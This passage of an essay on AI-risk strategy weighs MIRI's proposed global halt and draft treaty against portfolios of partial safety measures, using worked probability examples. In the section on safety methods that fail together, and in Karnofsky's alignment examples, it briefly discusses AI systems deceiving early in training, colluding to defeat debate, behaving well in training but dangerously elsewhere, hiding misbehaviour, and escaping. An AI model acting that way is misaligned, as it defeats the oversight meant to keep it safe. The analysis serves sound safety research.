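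Coral also uses "plan" in a weaker sense. Start-ups' business plans always turn out to be wrong, but writing one down tests whether there is any way to succeed, and later helps the founders notice when one of their beliefs was wrong. People could want such a plan at any odds. A portfolio should pass the same test, since measures that each help may still not be enough together for survival. Karnofsky does describe a way to succeed, in which cautious developers use safe, roughly human-level AI systems to outnumber and slow down the incautious ones.

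### Requirements that must all be met

Suppose survival requires five independent things, each with a 30% chance of happening. The chance of getting all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Doubling the chance of one of them raises the total to only 0.49%, and making one certain raises it to only 0.81%. But doubling all five chances multiplies the total by 32, to 7.8%.

This is a better reason to want a plan than the low starting odds. While the other four requirements stay at 30%, doubling the fifth adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of survival. Once the others have reached 60%, the same improvement adds 3.9 points, sixteen times as much. An alignment researcher therefore has a strong interest in whether anyone is dealing with the politics, and people working on the politics have the same interest in alignment research. In this example, one of Karnofsky's measures could still double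 the chance of survival while people neglected the rest, but most of its value would depend on what everyone else did.

Soares has made a list of what he thinks has to go right, which contains sixteen conditions in three groups:

- The state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be some way of using an early AGI that prevents others from destroying the world, a leading developer must know and accept it, and that developer must have enough time. Governments must not react in ways that prevent the rescue.
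- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, their work must be a central part of how developers build AGI, and they must do much of it without an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds the AGI has to behave well. It must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, its staff must notice warning signs and have the influence to act on them, and it must avoid splits and leaks that would hand the technology to others.

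Soares thinks survival is the unlikely outcome, because it requires people to get many things right, and failing at any one of them can be enough to cause ruin. He wrote the list because people kept getting this backwards. They thought he expected a catastrophe that humanity could bring about only through an unlikely feat of balance, and they couldn't see how he could be so confident of it. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI alone above 90% within our lifetimes.

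Soares tells his readers not to give each condition on the list a probability and multiply. He has warned against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their chances. Sixteen independent conditions with a 90% chance each would all hold only 19% of the time, so even someone optimistic about every item would end up pessimistic overall. But the conditions are correlated, because a world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. If the five requirements in the earlier example always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 30% instead of 0.24%.

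Some conditions can also stand in for others. Very good alignment methods might make up for a badly run developer, for example. Soares calls the list a toy model and says that his real views take more into account. The list also assumes that humanity will face the alignment problem under time pressure. People might avoid that, for instance by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. Soares is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, but the chance that one of them works sets a minimum for the chance of survival, however low the odds of meeting the list's conditions.

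His low odds come mostly from a single judgement about how competently humanity will act. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

If one cause lies behind most of the failures, a plan doesn't need a separate campaign for each of the sixteen conditions. Anything that made the people in charge understand the danger much better would improve many of the conditions at once. Soares doesn't expect a scare to do this by itself. He thinks a shock is more likely to leave the world in some stranger state than in the one he wants.

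### Counting progress in log-odds

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, a scale on which the logistic curve is a straight line. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, as much as one that moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

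Despite its name, the strategy is not a reason to stop working, since giving up would not raise the log-odds of survival. Yudkowsky did say he was trying a little less hard. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort adds the most percentage points near there.

Measuring progress this way weakens the argument that only a plan can help when the odds are low. Because bits add up, seven of them would raise a 1% chance of survival to 56%, whether they came from one plan or from seven unrelated projects that each doubled the odds. The seventh project would get credit for a gain of about 17 percentage points and the first for a gain of 1, but the last gain would be impossible without the earlier ones.

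Yudkowsky accepts that enough bits, or doublings of the odds, would mean survival, but he tells people not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits while bad news keeps making the situation worse. Three bits would raise a 1% chance to 7.5%, but would raise a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.0008%. His case against relying on partial measures therefore depends on how many doublings people can find and how many they will lose, not just on low starting odds. Someone who thinks the odds are 1% and that a few dozen good projects are available should be keen to pursue a portfolio of them.

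Yudkowsky also argues against desperate plans, in which someone assumes that a clever scheme will succeed, though it probably won't, because everyone will die if it fails. Amber suggests something similar in the 2017 dialogue when she can't see how to win. He objects that people who make one comforting assumption soon make others. Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each will all be true only 0.8% of the time, so a person who acts on all of them is preparing for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thinks such schemes usually do harm and take resources from more realistic work.

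If humanity survives, he expects it to be because people kept improving their real position until something turned out to be easier than they had thought, and they were ready to take advantage of it. No plan can count on that luck. This attitude suits a portfolio. By the same standard, pessimists who propose a plan need evidence that it will work, and the weakness of the alternatives is not such evidence.

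### The plan MIRI now proposes

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it now prioritizes policy, communications and governance research over technical alignment research. It said it wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

MIRI distrusts compromise much as Coral distrusts advisers. Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that this will turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into "ineffective compromises". Compromise works well when half a measure gives about half the benefit. But if AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, a law that lets every company go slightly past that level may give no lasting protection. MIRI therefore thinks policymakers will pass and enforce strong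 enough laws only if they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It has chosen to be blunt about this, and says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but water down their message in public.

While it works towards a shutdown, MIRI asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the procedures and international controls on computing power they would need to halt dangerous development quickly if they later decided to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers compared this route with several others, including light regulation like today's and a world in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow each other down. They concluded that every route except "Off Switch and Halt" seemed to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

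The fullest version of the plan is a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, because they lead in AI, and other countries would join later.

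The draft would control AI mainly through chips, since software is much harder to monitor. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML builds, so inspectors would have few places to watch. States would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s into monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that much computing power.

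The treaty would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations and could not carry out any run above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ when further training an existing model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the general limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips, because such research would gradually let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. It allows narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis.

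American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve large runs. A council of the two countries would govern by unanimous agreement, and either country could withdraw with twelve months' notice. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, the signatories could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

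In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say they believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They add that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. In reply to doubts about political will, MIRI says that governments often seem certain not to do something until they suddenly do it, for example after a crisis. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026) that he wants the two countries to track AI chips as they would the material for nuclear weapons. He thinks an agreement between them would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone.

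### Whether the halt escapes the same arithmetic

A treaty would save humanity only if five things went right. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree, inspectors would have to detect cheating, other countries would have to comply or be prevented from building the dangerous system, and the agreement would have to survive as training methods improved. Researchers would then have to use the time to solve alignment. If these requirements were independent and each had a 60% chance of being met, the plan would work 7.8% of the time. The 60% is invented, but anyone persuaded by the length of Soares's list should be willing to make a similar list for the treaty.

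MIRI can answer that the requirements aren't independent. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill their citizens would be more likely to sign an agreement, allow inspections and keep the agreement going. A halt would also remove some items from Soares's list, such as the need for a particular company to keep its lead for several years. This is a good answer to the political part of the problem. But shared belief among politicians would do less to help scientists solve alignment, and MIRI's own account of alignment gives little reason to expect a quick solution.

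The plan also includes many partial measures. In MIRI's path to adoption, the two countries begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They track chips at home, share limited information, open secure channels between officials and develop voluntary commitments. They negotiate verifiable limits on training only later. MIRI also called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, "an exciting step". So MIRI welcomes some incomplete measures, at least when it thinks they lead towards a stronger one.

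Karnofsky's portfolio could also eventually lead to a version of the halt. He imagines a few companies adopting loose, voluntary standards, which create a market for auditors and people who design safety tests. Governments then hire those people and copy their methods. Eventually the United States enforces the rules abroad, or blocks AI development there, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. He thinks people give up on international standards too easily because they assume that these require a treaty.

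The two sides disagree more about how to get there. Karnofsky expects loose rules to become stricter over time, and thinks that even rules companies can game would push them towards caution. MIRI expects politics to weaken any proposal, so it asks for everything it wants at the outset. Either could be right about a particular law, and no one can tell which from humanity's baseline odds.

Some campaigners for a ban go further than MIRI. ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, has shared with members of Congress a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat. But his campaign needs time to succeed, so even on his own view he has a reason to want some delay.

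Soares offers a case for stopping that doesn't depend on very low odds. He told Exame that people should read the title of his book like a warning that everyone will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus on the way down, but it makes sense to stop the bus before arguing about the exact chances. Someone who put the risk at 20% could accept this argument and support a halt without believing that everything else was hopeless, provided they thought a halt was achievable and its drawbacks acceptable.

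### When the plan competes with the fallback

Even if partial measures add up, people may have to choose between them and the plan. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz summarises and disputes his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He supports Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so he places much of humanity's chance of survival in Plan C. He objects to SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which tells companies, countries and employees who take the danger seriously to stop work on superintelligence even if others carry on. He thinks Plan C needs such people inside the AI companies, so persuading them to leave to improve the chance of a pause would damage the fallback.

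An example with invented numbers shows why the baseline odds matter here. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global halt, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with a halt and a 20% chance without one. Its total chance of survival is 26%. A campaign then raises the chance of a halt to 15%, but drives away so many careful people that the chance of surviving without one falls from 20% to 15%. The total drops to just under 25%, so the campaign did slightly more harm than good.

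Now suppose that humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving without a halt. Its total chance of survival starts at 8.9%. The same campaign raises the chance of a halt to 15% and cuts the chance of surviving without one by a quarter, to 0.75%. This time the total rises to 12.6%.

In this example, low odds of surviving without the plan favour concentrating on it, because little would be lost if the fallback got worse. But the plan still needs a reasonable chance of success, and the example assumes that the campaign weakens the fallback. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm obviously works, and that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

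## The case for many partial measures

If humanity has a fair chance of surviving without a global halt, that chance is worth improving, and many people can work on it at once without agreeing on one plan. Karnofsky thinks humanity has such a chance, and puts it above 10% even if the groups working on AI risk hardly grow and make no very surprising discoveries. Doubling the odds would add about 8 percentage points to a 10% chance, but only about 1 point to a 1% chance. He thinks humanity is somewhere on the slope of the logistic curve, where every improvement helps, rather than stuck at the bottom.

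Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof lies with people who call an AI takeover almost certain, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and they have to rule out the many ways in which people could get lucky. For example, companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and reward only the arguments that hold up under scrutiny. They could also search hard for situations in which a system misbehaves and train the misbehaviour away. None of this needs a breakthrough, and companies might pay for it just to avoid lawsuits. Karnofsky lists many ways these measures could fail, but he wouldn't be shocked if they worked on systems of about human ability.

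He expects society to handle the problem badly, with loopholes in standards, imperfect security, and some reckless people at even the best AI companies. But he says most successful human ventures look like dumpster fires from close up. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that nobody has set off a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945. Flawed measures can still help, just as a mosquito net with big holes may still prevent malaria.

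These examples show that messy efforts can succeed, but not how often, since failed efforts are messy too. The people who eradicated smallpox could respond to each new outbreak, while the pessimists think a bad enough failure with AI would leave nobody to respond. Karnofsky's 10% is a judgement about luck that a committed pessimist won't share.

### A little success and a lot of success

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky asks, for each kind of intervention, what a small improvement would achieve and what a big success would achieve if the other three kinds were going badly. Voluntary standards are his most detailed example.

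He imagines a rule for any AI that seems able to survive on its own, meaning it could make thousands of copies of itself, fund them with tens of millions of dollars, and withstand a few private companies trying to shut it down. Under this rule, a company that built such a system could not release it, or build anything much larger, until outside testers had tried to break its security and the company had publicly explained why it believed the system was aligned.

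In the small success, several leading companies adopt this rule, some because they believe in it and others because they want good publicity or expect regulation anyway. Companies that don't adopt it start to look odd and have more trouble attracting staff and customers. A company can game the rule by picking a lenient auditor, and can abandon it as long as it discloses this. Karnofsky thinks the rule would still help, because bad press and unhappy employees would discourage companies from scaling up a system that nobody could show to be safe. Managers would have a business reason to ask whether alignment research was making progress, and anyone with a good alignment method would find eager buyers.

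In the big success scenario, governments turn the rule into law and give auditors wide discretion to declare a system unsafe. Somebody could still build a dangerous AI, but the difficulty and risk would slow everyone down. Companies would spend far more on alignment. If that research failed, more limited systems might become commercially attractive. If it worked well enough for the first human-level systems, people could use those systems to design better standards and enforcement.

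Many outcomes lie between these two, and most of them would do some good. That is the main advantage of a portfolio over a chain of steps that must all succeed. But even the small success requires companies to keep a promise once it starts costing them money, and events since 2023 have tested whether they will.

The other interventions fit the pattern less well. In alignment research, the big success would be a cheap method that works however capable the AI is, which Karnofsky thinks is unlikely to arrive soon. A small success could also help standards. For example, researchers might train an AI until it seemed perfectly behaved, then catch it looking for chances to misbehave in secret. Karnofsky thinks even one convincing case could make a big difference to the argument for standards. For information security, he has no real story of a big success, apart from a "somewhat far-fetched" one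 in which early AI systems help build an environment that can contain misaligned systems more capable than humans. Better security would mostly protect gains made elsewhere.

### Measures that people with different views can support

In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looks for measures that help, or at least do roughly no harm, according to many different views about AI strategy. He then favours the most neglected of these measures. Some people want an indefinite international pause and others want the United States to race ahead of China, and Todd doesn't want his efforts to depend on who is right.

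Todd ends up with eleven priorities. Alignment research, outside testing and better security at AI companies are on both his list and Karnofsky's. Todd adds protection against engineered pandemics, preventing any person, company or country from gaining unchecked power, and agreeing in advance on what to do if an AI crosses certain "red lines". One emergency measure would be a way to switch off the chips that an escaped AI was using. Todd leaves out supporting a careful AI company, which Karnofsky called the trickiest item on his own list.

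Todd doubts that an indefinite pause is feasible and isn't sure it would be desirable. But he thinks a delay of even one year could reduce the risk significantly while giving up little, especially if it came just as AI systems became able to speed up AI research. Ideally, he would spread an intelligence explosion over ten years rather than the 3 to 12 months it might take by default. Political will could appear suddenly, perhaps after an AI escapes, so he wants people to work out now how countries would verify a slowdown. MIRI asks for an off-switch for much the same reasons, and he and MIRI could support much of the same preparatory work.

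If one of the contested views is right, the most valuable measure may be one that everyone else rejects, and a list of widely accepted measures would leave it out. Todd makes improving the list his eleventh priority, and he writes that every intervention could easily make things worse and that anyone who is confident of helping is wrong.

Lack of time can also lead people to partial measures. Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, says the best policymakers can now hope for is to deal with 80% of the risks, using 20% of the effort they would have made if AI had progressed more slowly and they had started earlier. He isn't sure that even this is possible. Dealing with 80% of the risks would be an excellent result unless one of the remaining risks killed everyone.

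### A portfolio for pessimists

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is much more pessimistic than Karnofsky or Todd. In *Every point of intervention* (December 2025), he assumes that AGI will kill everyone by default, but still concludes that people should pursue a wide range of strategies.

Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a disaster that happens only if five events all occur. If the events are independent and each has a 90% chance, the disaster has a 59% chance. Lowering each event's chance to 80% would reduce the disaster's chance to 33%. He uses the example to ask how much people could lower the disaster's probability, and warns that treating the 59% as a forecast would commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

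Each event may also have several possible causes. For instance, any of several funders might pay for a research group, and only some of them may be easy to persuade to stop. People can then easily make the event slightly less likely, but will find it hard to prevent altogether. In his example, even slight reductions are useful.

Meeting one condition on Soares's list achieves little until people meet the others, but in Benson-Tilsen's example, making any one event less likely helps right away. Lowering the probability of the first event from 90% to 80% reduces the chance of disaster by 6.6 percentage points. Doing the same for the fifth event, once the other four are at 80%, reduces it by 4.1 points. The first reduction therefore helps the most, and it helps even if no others follow. Ruling out any one event completely would prevent the disaster, even if people had neglected the other four.

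Building a dangerous AI system requires money, chips, researchers and permission, so a campaign could prevent it by removing any one of these. But once such a system exists, people may need many things to go right to survive.

This may be why most of Benson-Tilsen's suggestions aim to stop AGI research before it succeeds. He wants an international treaty, but he also wants philanthropists and universities to stop supporting the research, and professors who do it to face the disapproval they would get for helping to sell cigarettes to teenagers. He compares the strategy to a full-court press in basketball, in which defenders pressure the other team over the whole court instead of waiting near their own basket. Somebody trying to alert the French government told him the work might not matter, since most people in AI policy look to the United States and China. He argued that it was valuable,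 partly because so few others were doing it.

His portfolio would leave out some of Karnofsky's measures because, he writes, most plans don't help and many do harm, mainly those that give money, talent or social support to research on making AI more capable. A careful AI company provides all three, so the two men could agree that humanity needs a portfolio and still oppose each other's work.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then consider the separate ways humanity might survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this approach because separating the possible ways of surviving helps people reach better-justified probabilities. People who use the approach still have to decide how much those possibilities depend on each other.

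Benson-Tilsen expects his five events to depend on each other a good deal. If campaigners can't convince major countries to ban AGI research, they probably can't convince the researchers to stop either. If the five events always happened together, the chance of disaster would be 90%, compared with 59% if they were independent. He thinks people should look for whatever links the events. Perhaps one funder is paying for several of them, or perhaps the danger doesn't feel real to anyone involved. Changing that link could make several of the events less likely at once.

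### Safety methods that fail together

Engineers in dangerous industries use defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. AI companies increasingly describe their safety work this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of stacking depends on the protections failing for different reasons. Ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same situations, all ten would still fail 10% of the time.

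Even a small overlap in the methods' weaknesses limits how much they can reduce the risk. If there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten methods, adding a hundred more with the same weakness will never bring the risk below 5%.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that could make a method fail. The conditions included a sudden jump in ability, deception that begins early in training, and collusion between AI systems. The three cheapest methods turned out to have almost the same weaknesses:

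- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs.
- A version of it in which another AI gives the ratings, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system and hopes that it will do better than its teacher.

All three can fail under the same five conditions, and the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

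More varied methods could help. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This might expose a deceptive system, but it fails if the two collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It needs no judge, but a system that learned to deceive early enough might fool it. Dung and Mai think the two methods could cover most of each other's weaknesses. Both would still fail if the system behaved well in training and dangerously elsewhere, as the pessimists expect in the sharp left turn. Of the seven methods, only Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions and explain observations without pursuing goals, avoids this weakness. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong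 reason not to use it.

They describe the analysis as exploratory. They reasoned from published research, ran no tests, and left out monitoring and governance. Karnofsky's four kinds of intervention differ from each other far more than these seven methods do. For example, a flaw in how people rate an AI's answers wouldn't help a foreign spy. But fierce competition could weaken standards, make a careful company hurry, and leave security underfunded at the same time.

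Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a method that fails in different situations from the others, even if it is less reliable than one that fails in the same situations. Ten similar projects may therefore offer less protection than they seem to, and an eleventh should take a different approach.

### Plans that can lose a step

Michael Dickens applies similar reasoning to whole plans in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He calls a plan depth-first if it is a series of steps that each depend on some condition, so that the plan fails if any condition is false. Karnofsky uses "plan" in a similar sense. Dickens thinks Google's safety plan of April 2025 was the best that any leading AI company had published, but he found eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. For instance, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, and Google must devote enough computing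 power to alignment research even when other uses would be more profitable. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, there would be a 43% chance that all eight held.

A breadth-first plan combines measures that can work even if others fail. Suppose a plan has three measures, each of which needs a different condition to be true, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. If the plan needs only one of the measures to work, it has an 87.5% chance of success. A plan that needs all three conditions to be true has a 12.5% chance.

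Google's plan has some of this breadth. The company tries to train its models not to pursue the wrong goals, and separately tries to limit the damage if that training fails. Dickens wants much more breadth, and wants governments to make companies plan for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress.

He considers breadth compatible with a halt. The broadest plan he has found, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommends a halt. As he reads it, a halt depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. MIRI's draft treaty still depends on several conditions, and a breadth-first plan would include steps to take if the United States and China never signed it.

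### Choosing without knowing the odds

People with limited time and money still have to decide what to work on, and nobody knows humanity's baseline odds of survival. An example with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the chance of survival is either 1% (the bleak case) or 50% (the hopeful case). A portfolio of partial measures would double the odds in both cases. A single plan would have a 5% chance of raising the chance of survival to 50% in the bleak case, and would do nothing in the hopeful case.

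In the bleak case, the portfolio adds about 1 percentage point and the plan adds 2.45 on average, so the plan is better. In the hopeful case, the portfolio adds about 17 points and the plan adds none. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect about 9 points from the portfolio and about 1 from the plan. If q is the probability of the bleak case, the plan is better when

2.45q > 0.98q + 16.67(1 − q)

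This is true when q is above about 92%. Someone who is 90% sure the situation is bleak should still choose the portfolio, because most of the expected benefit comes from the remaining 10%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | How sure of the bleak case one must be for the plan to win |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Survival in the bleak case is one in a million | 87% |
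| Survival in the hopeful case is 20% | 90% |
| The plan has a 20% chance of working | 65% |
| The plan has a 2% chance of working | The plan never wins |
| The portfolio raises the odds by only 10% | 50% |

Making the bleak case ten thousand times worse hardly changes the answer, which depends much more on how well the plan and the portfolio work. A pessimist could therefore defend the plan better by showing that a halt is achievable, or that partial measures barely help, than by arguing that the bleak case is even worse.

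The example slightly understates the plan's value, since a global halt would probably help in the hopeful case too. But if the plan also had a 5% chance of raising 50% to 80% in that case, the threshold would only fall from 92% to 91%. The example also assumes that the portfolio does no harm, which many pessimists dispute.

Two people can agree on humanity's overall chance of survival and still make different choices. Suppose one is 95% sure of the bleak case and gives the hopeful case 5%, which makes the overall chance about 3.5%. The other is sure that the chance is 3.5%. Under the original assumptions, the first person expects the portfolio to add 1.8 percentage points and the plan to add 2.3, so they choose the plan. The second person also expects 2.3 points from the plan, but expects 3.2 from the portfolio. They differ because doubling the odds nearly doubles a 3.5% chance of survival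 but can't double a 50% chance, and the first person's overall chance comes mostly from the 50% case. We therefore can't tell from p(doom) alone whether someone should prefer the portfolio or the plan. We also need to know how confident they are and what they think the alternatives look like.

### Competition for money and political will

People can pursue both partial measures and a halt if there are enough resources for both, but partial measures may use up resources that a halt needs. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. He found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. Technical and policy research reduces risk only when governments and companies adopt its recommendations, so another research project may add little if nobody is persuading them to.

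*Best practices already exist* makes the stronger claim that the field lacks political will rather than good ideas. It cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. He put it at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. The post's author now expects a significantly smaller drop in risk.

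By Greenblatt's estimates, a strong agreement would multiply the odds of avoiding a takeover by about 11. But the estimates also start from a 55% chance of avoiding one, and at that level partial measures help a lot. A portfolio of them that doubled the odds would raise the chance to 71%. A campaign for the agreement would need more than a 40% chance of success to do better, and an even higher chance if the agreement would reduce risk by less than Greenblatt thought.

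The competition argument is strongest in the bleak case from the earlier example, where the plan alone adds 2.45 points. If people also pursue the portfolio and this lowers the plan's chance of working from 5% to 4%, the two together add about 2.9 points, so it is worth doing both. If the plan's chance falls to 3%, they add slightly less than the plan alone. A pessimist should therefore oppose the portfolio on these grounds only if it reduces the plan's chance of working by about two-fifths or more.

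How much partial measures get in the way of a halt to AI development depends on which measures are chosen. Outside testing, tracking chips and working out how to verify a slowdown would all make a halt easier to carry out. A law that leaves politicians feeling they have dealt with the problem could make a halt harder to pass. A careful AI company probably conflicts most directly with a halt, because it hires people who might otherwise campaign for one and needs AI development to continue in order to make money.

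### When other dangers remain

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem for pessimists. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk is less valuable if the risks are high, because someone we save from one danger may soon die from another.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

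V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both cases, because when the risk is higher, halving it removes a larger chance of extinction but saves a shorter future. Lowering the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points, is instead worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

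The effect is large in practice. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examined an estimate of the cost of saving lives by spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. One version of the original estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. This rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 when he included a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, but stayed at $18 to $50 when the total risk was 1%.

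Thorstad allows an important exception when the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, because surviving the dangerous period then brings a long future. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and should do a lot to survive it. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die, and might as well enjoy the time left. In his model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century.

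Many people who worry about AI think the danger will pass because they expect that an aligned superintelligence could manage the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and says it raises too many questions to discuss in the paper. Readers of Riley Harris's summary of the paper disagreed about whether he should have left it out. One called the omission a straw man, because AGI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another thought the omission was reasonable, because that expectation would need a long separate argument.

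A reader commenting on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complained that Thorstad gives too little weight to the chance that his model is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will last only two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. They should value the same cut in risk at about 1.7 centuries. Most of that value comes from the 10% chance of the hopeful case, as can also happen in the choice between a plan and a portfolio.

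Thorstad's argument doesn't favour a single plan over many partial measures. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving other dangers, each percentage point added to its chance of surviving AI raises its overall chance by half a point, whether the gain comes from a treaty or from better security. His argument has more force when applied to the separate dangers that AI poses. Preventing the theft of a powerful AI does little good if the company that built it is about to lose control of it anyway.

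## The case that safety work does harm

A portfolio of partial measures is worth pursuing only if most of them don't raise the risk. Many people who worry about AI think some do, especially careful AI companies. Karnofsky noted in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that his audience often seemed to assume such projects were net harmful.

### Speeding up the race

One critic, replying to Karnofsky in the comments, argued that a careful company makes the race worse by keeping up, because the pressure leads the company in front to build faster and release its products with less care. The critic guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought forward the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by three to five months. The critic attributed most of that speedup to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which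 they thought OpenAI had released sooner because of Anthropic.

Karnofsky answered that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, he argued, research would have continued and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much. Early releases also attract policymakers' attention sooner, which is an advantage for those who want regulation. The critic replied that an early release brings transformative AI forward by at least as many months as the product was early, because a hit product draws in money, chips and researchers, which speed up all later work.

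Karnofsky seems to be right that the effect wouldn't automatically grow. If an early release only moves the growth of investment forward by three months, everything afterwards comes at most three months early. The effect is larger only if investment then grows faster than it otherwise would have, and the critic gave no evidence of that. Karnofsky and the critic also disagreed about what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, and neither had much evidence. Karnofsky expected plenty of competition whatever any one company did. The critic thought that almost nobody else was close to OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and distrusted arguments that somebody else would have done the same anyway.

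Karnofsky's view had changed with the circumstances. In mid-2022 he was much more negative about careful AI companies, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT the race was already under way, so one more competitor made less difference. He remained ambivalent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. That is a reason for Anthropic to stay in the race, but it has no bearing on whether the company should have entered, so founding Anthropic could have done harm and closing it now could do harm too.

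Karnofsky's main safeguard, that a careful company should release nothing more advanced than its competitors have, may also be out of date. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a 2026 post, Anthropic has since taken the lead. A leading company can follow his suggestion only by holding back its best models until a competitor catches up.

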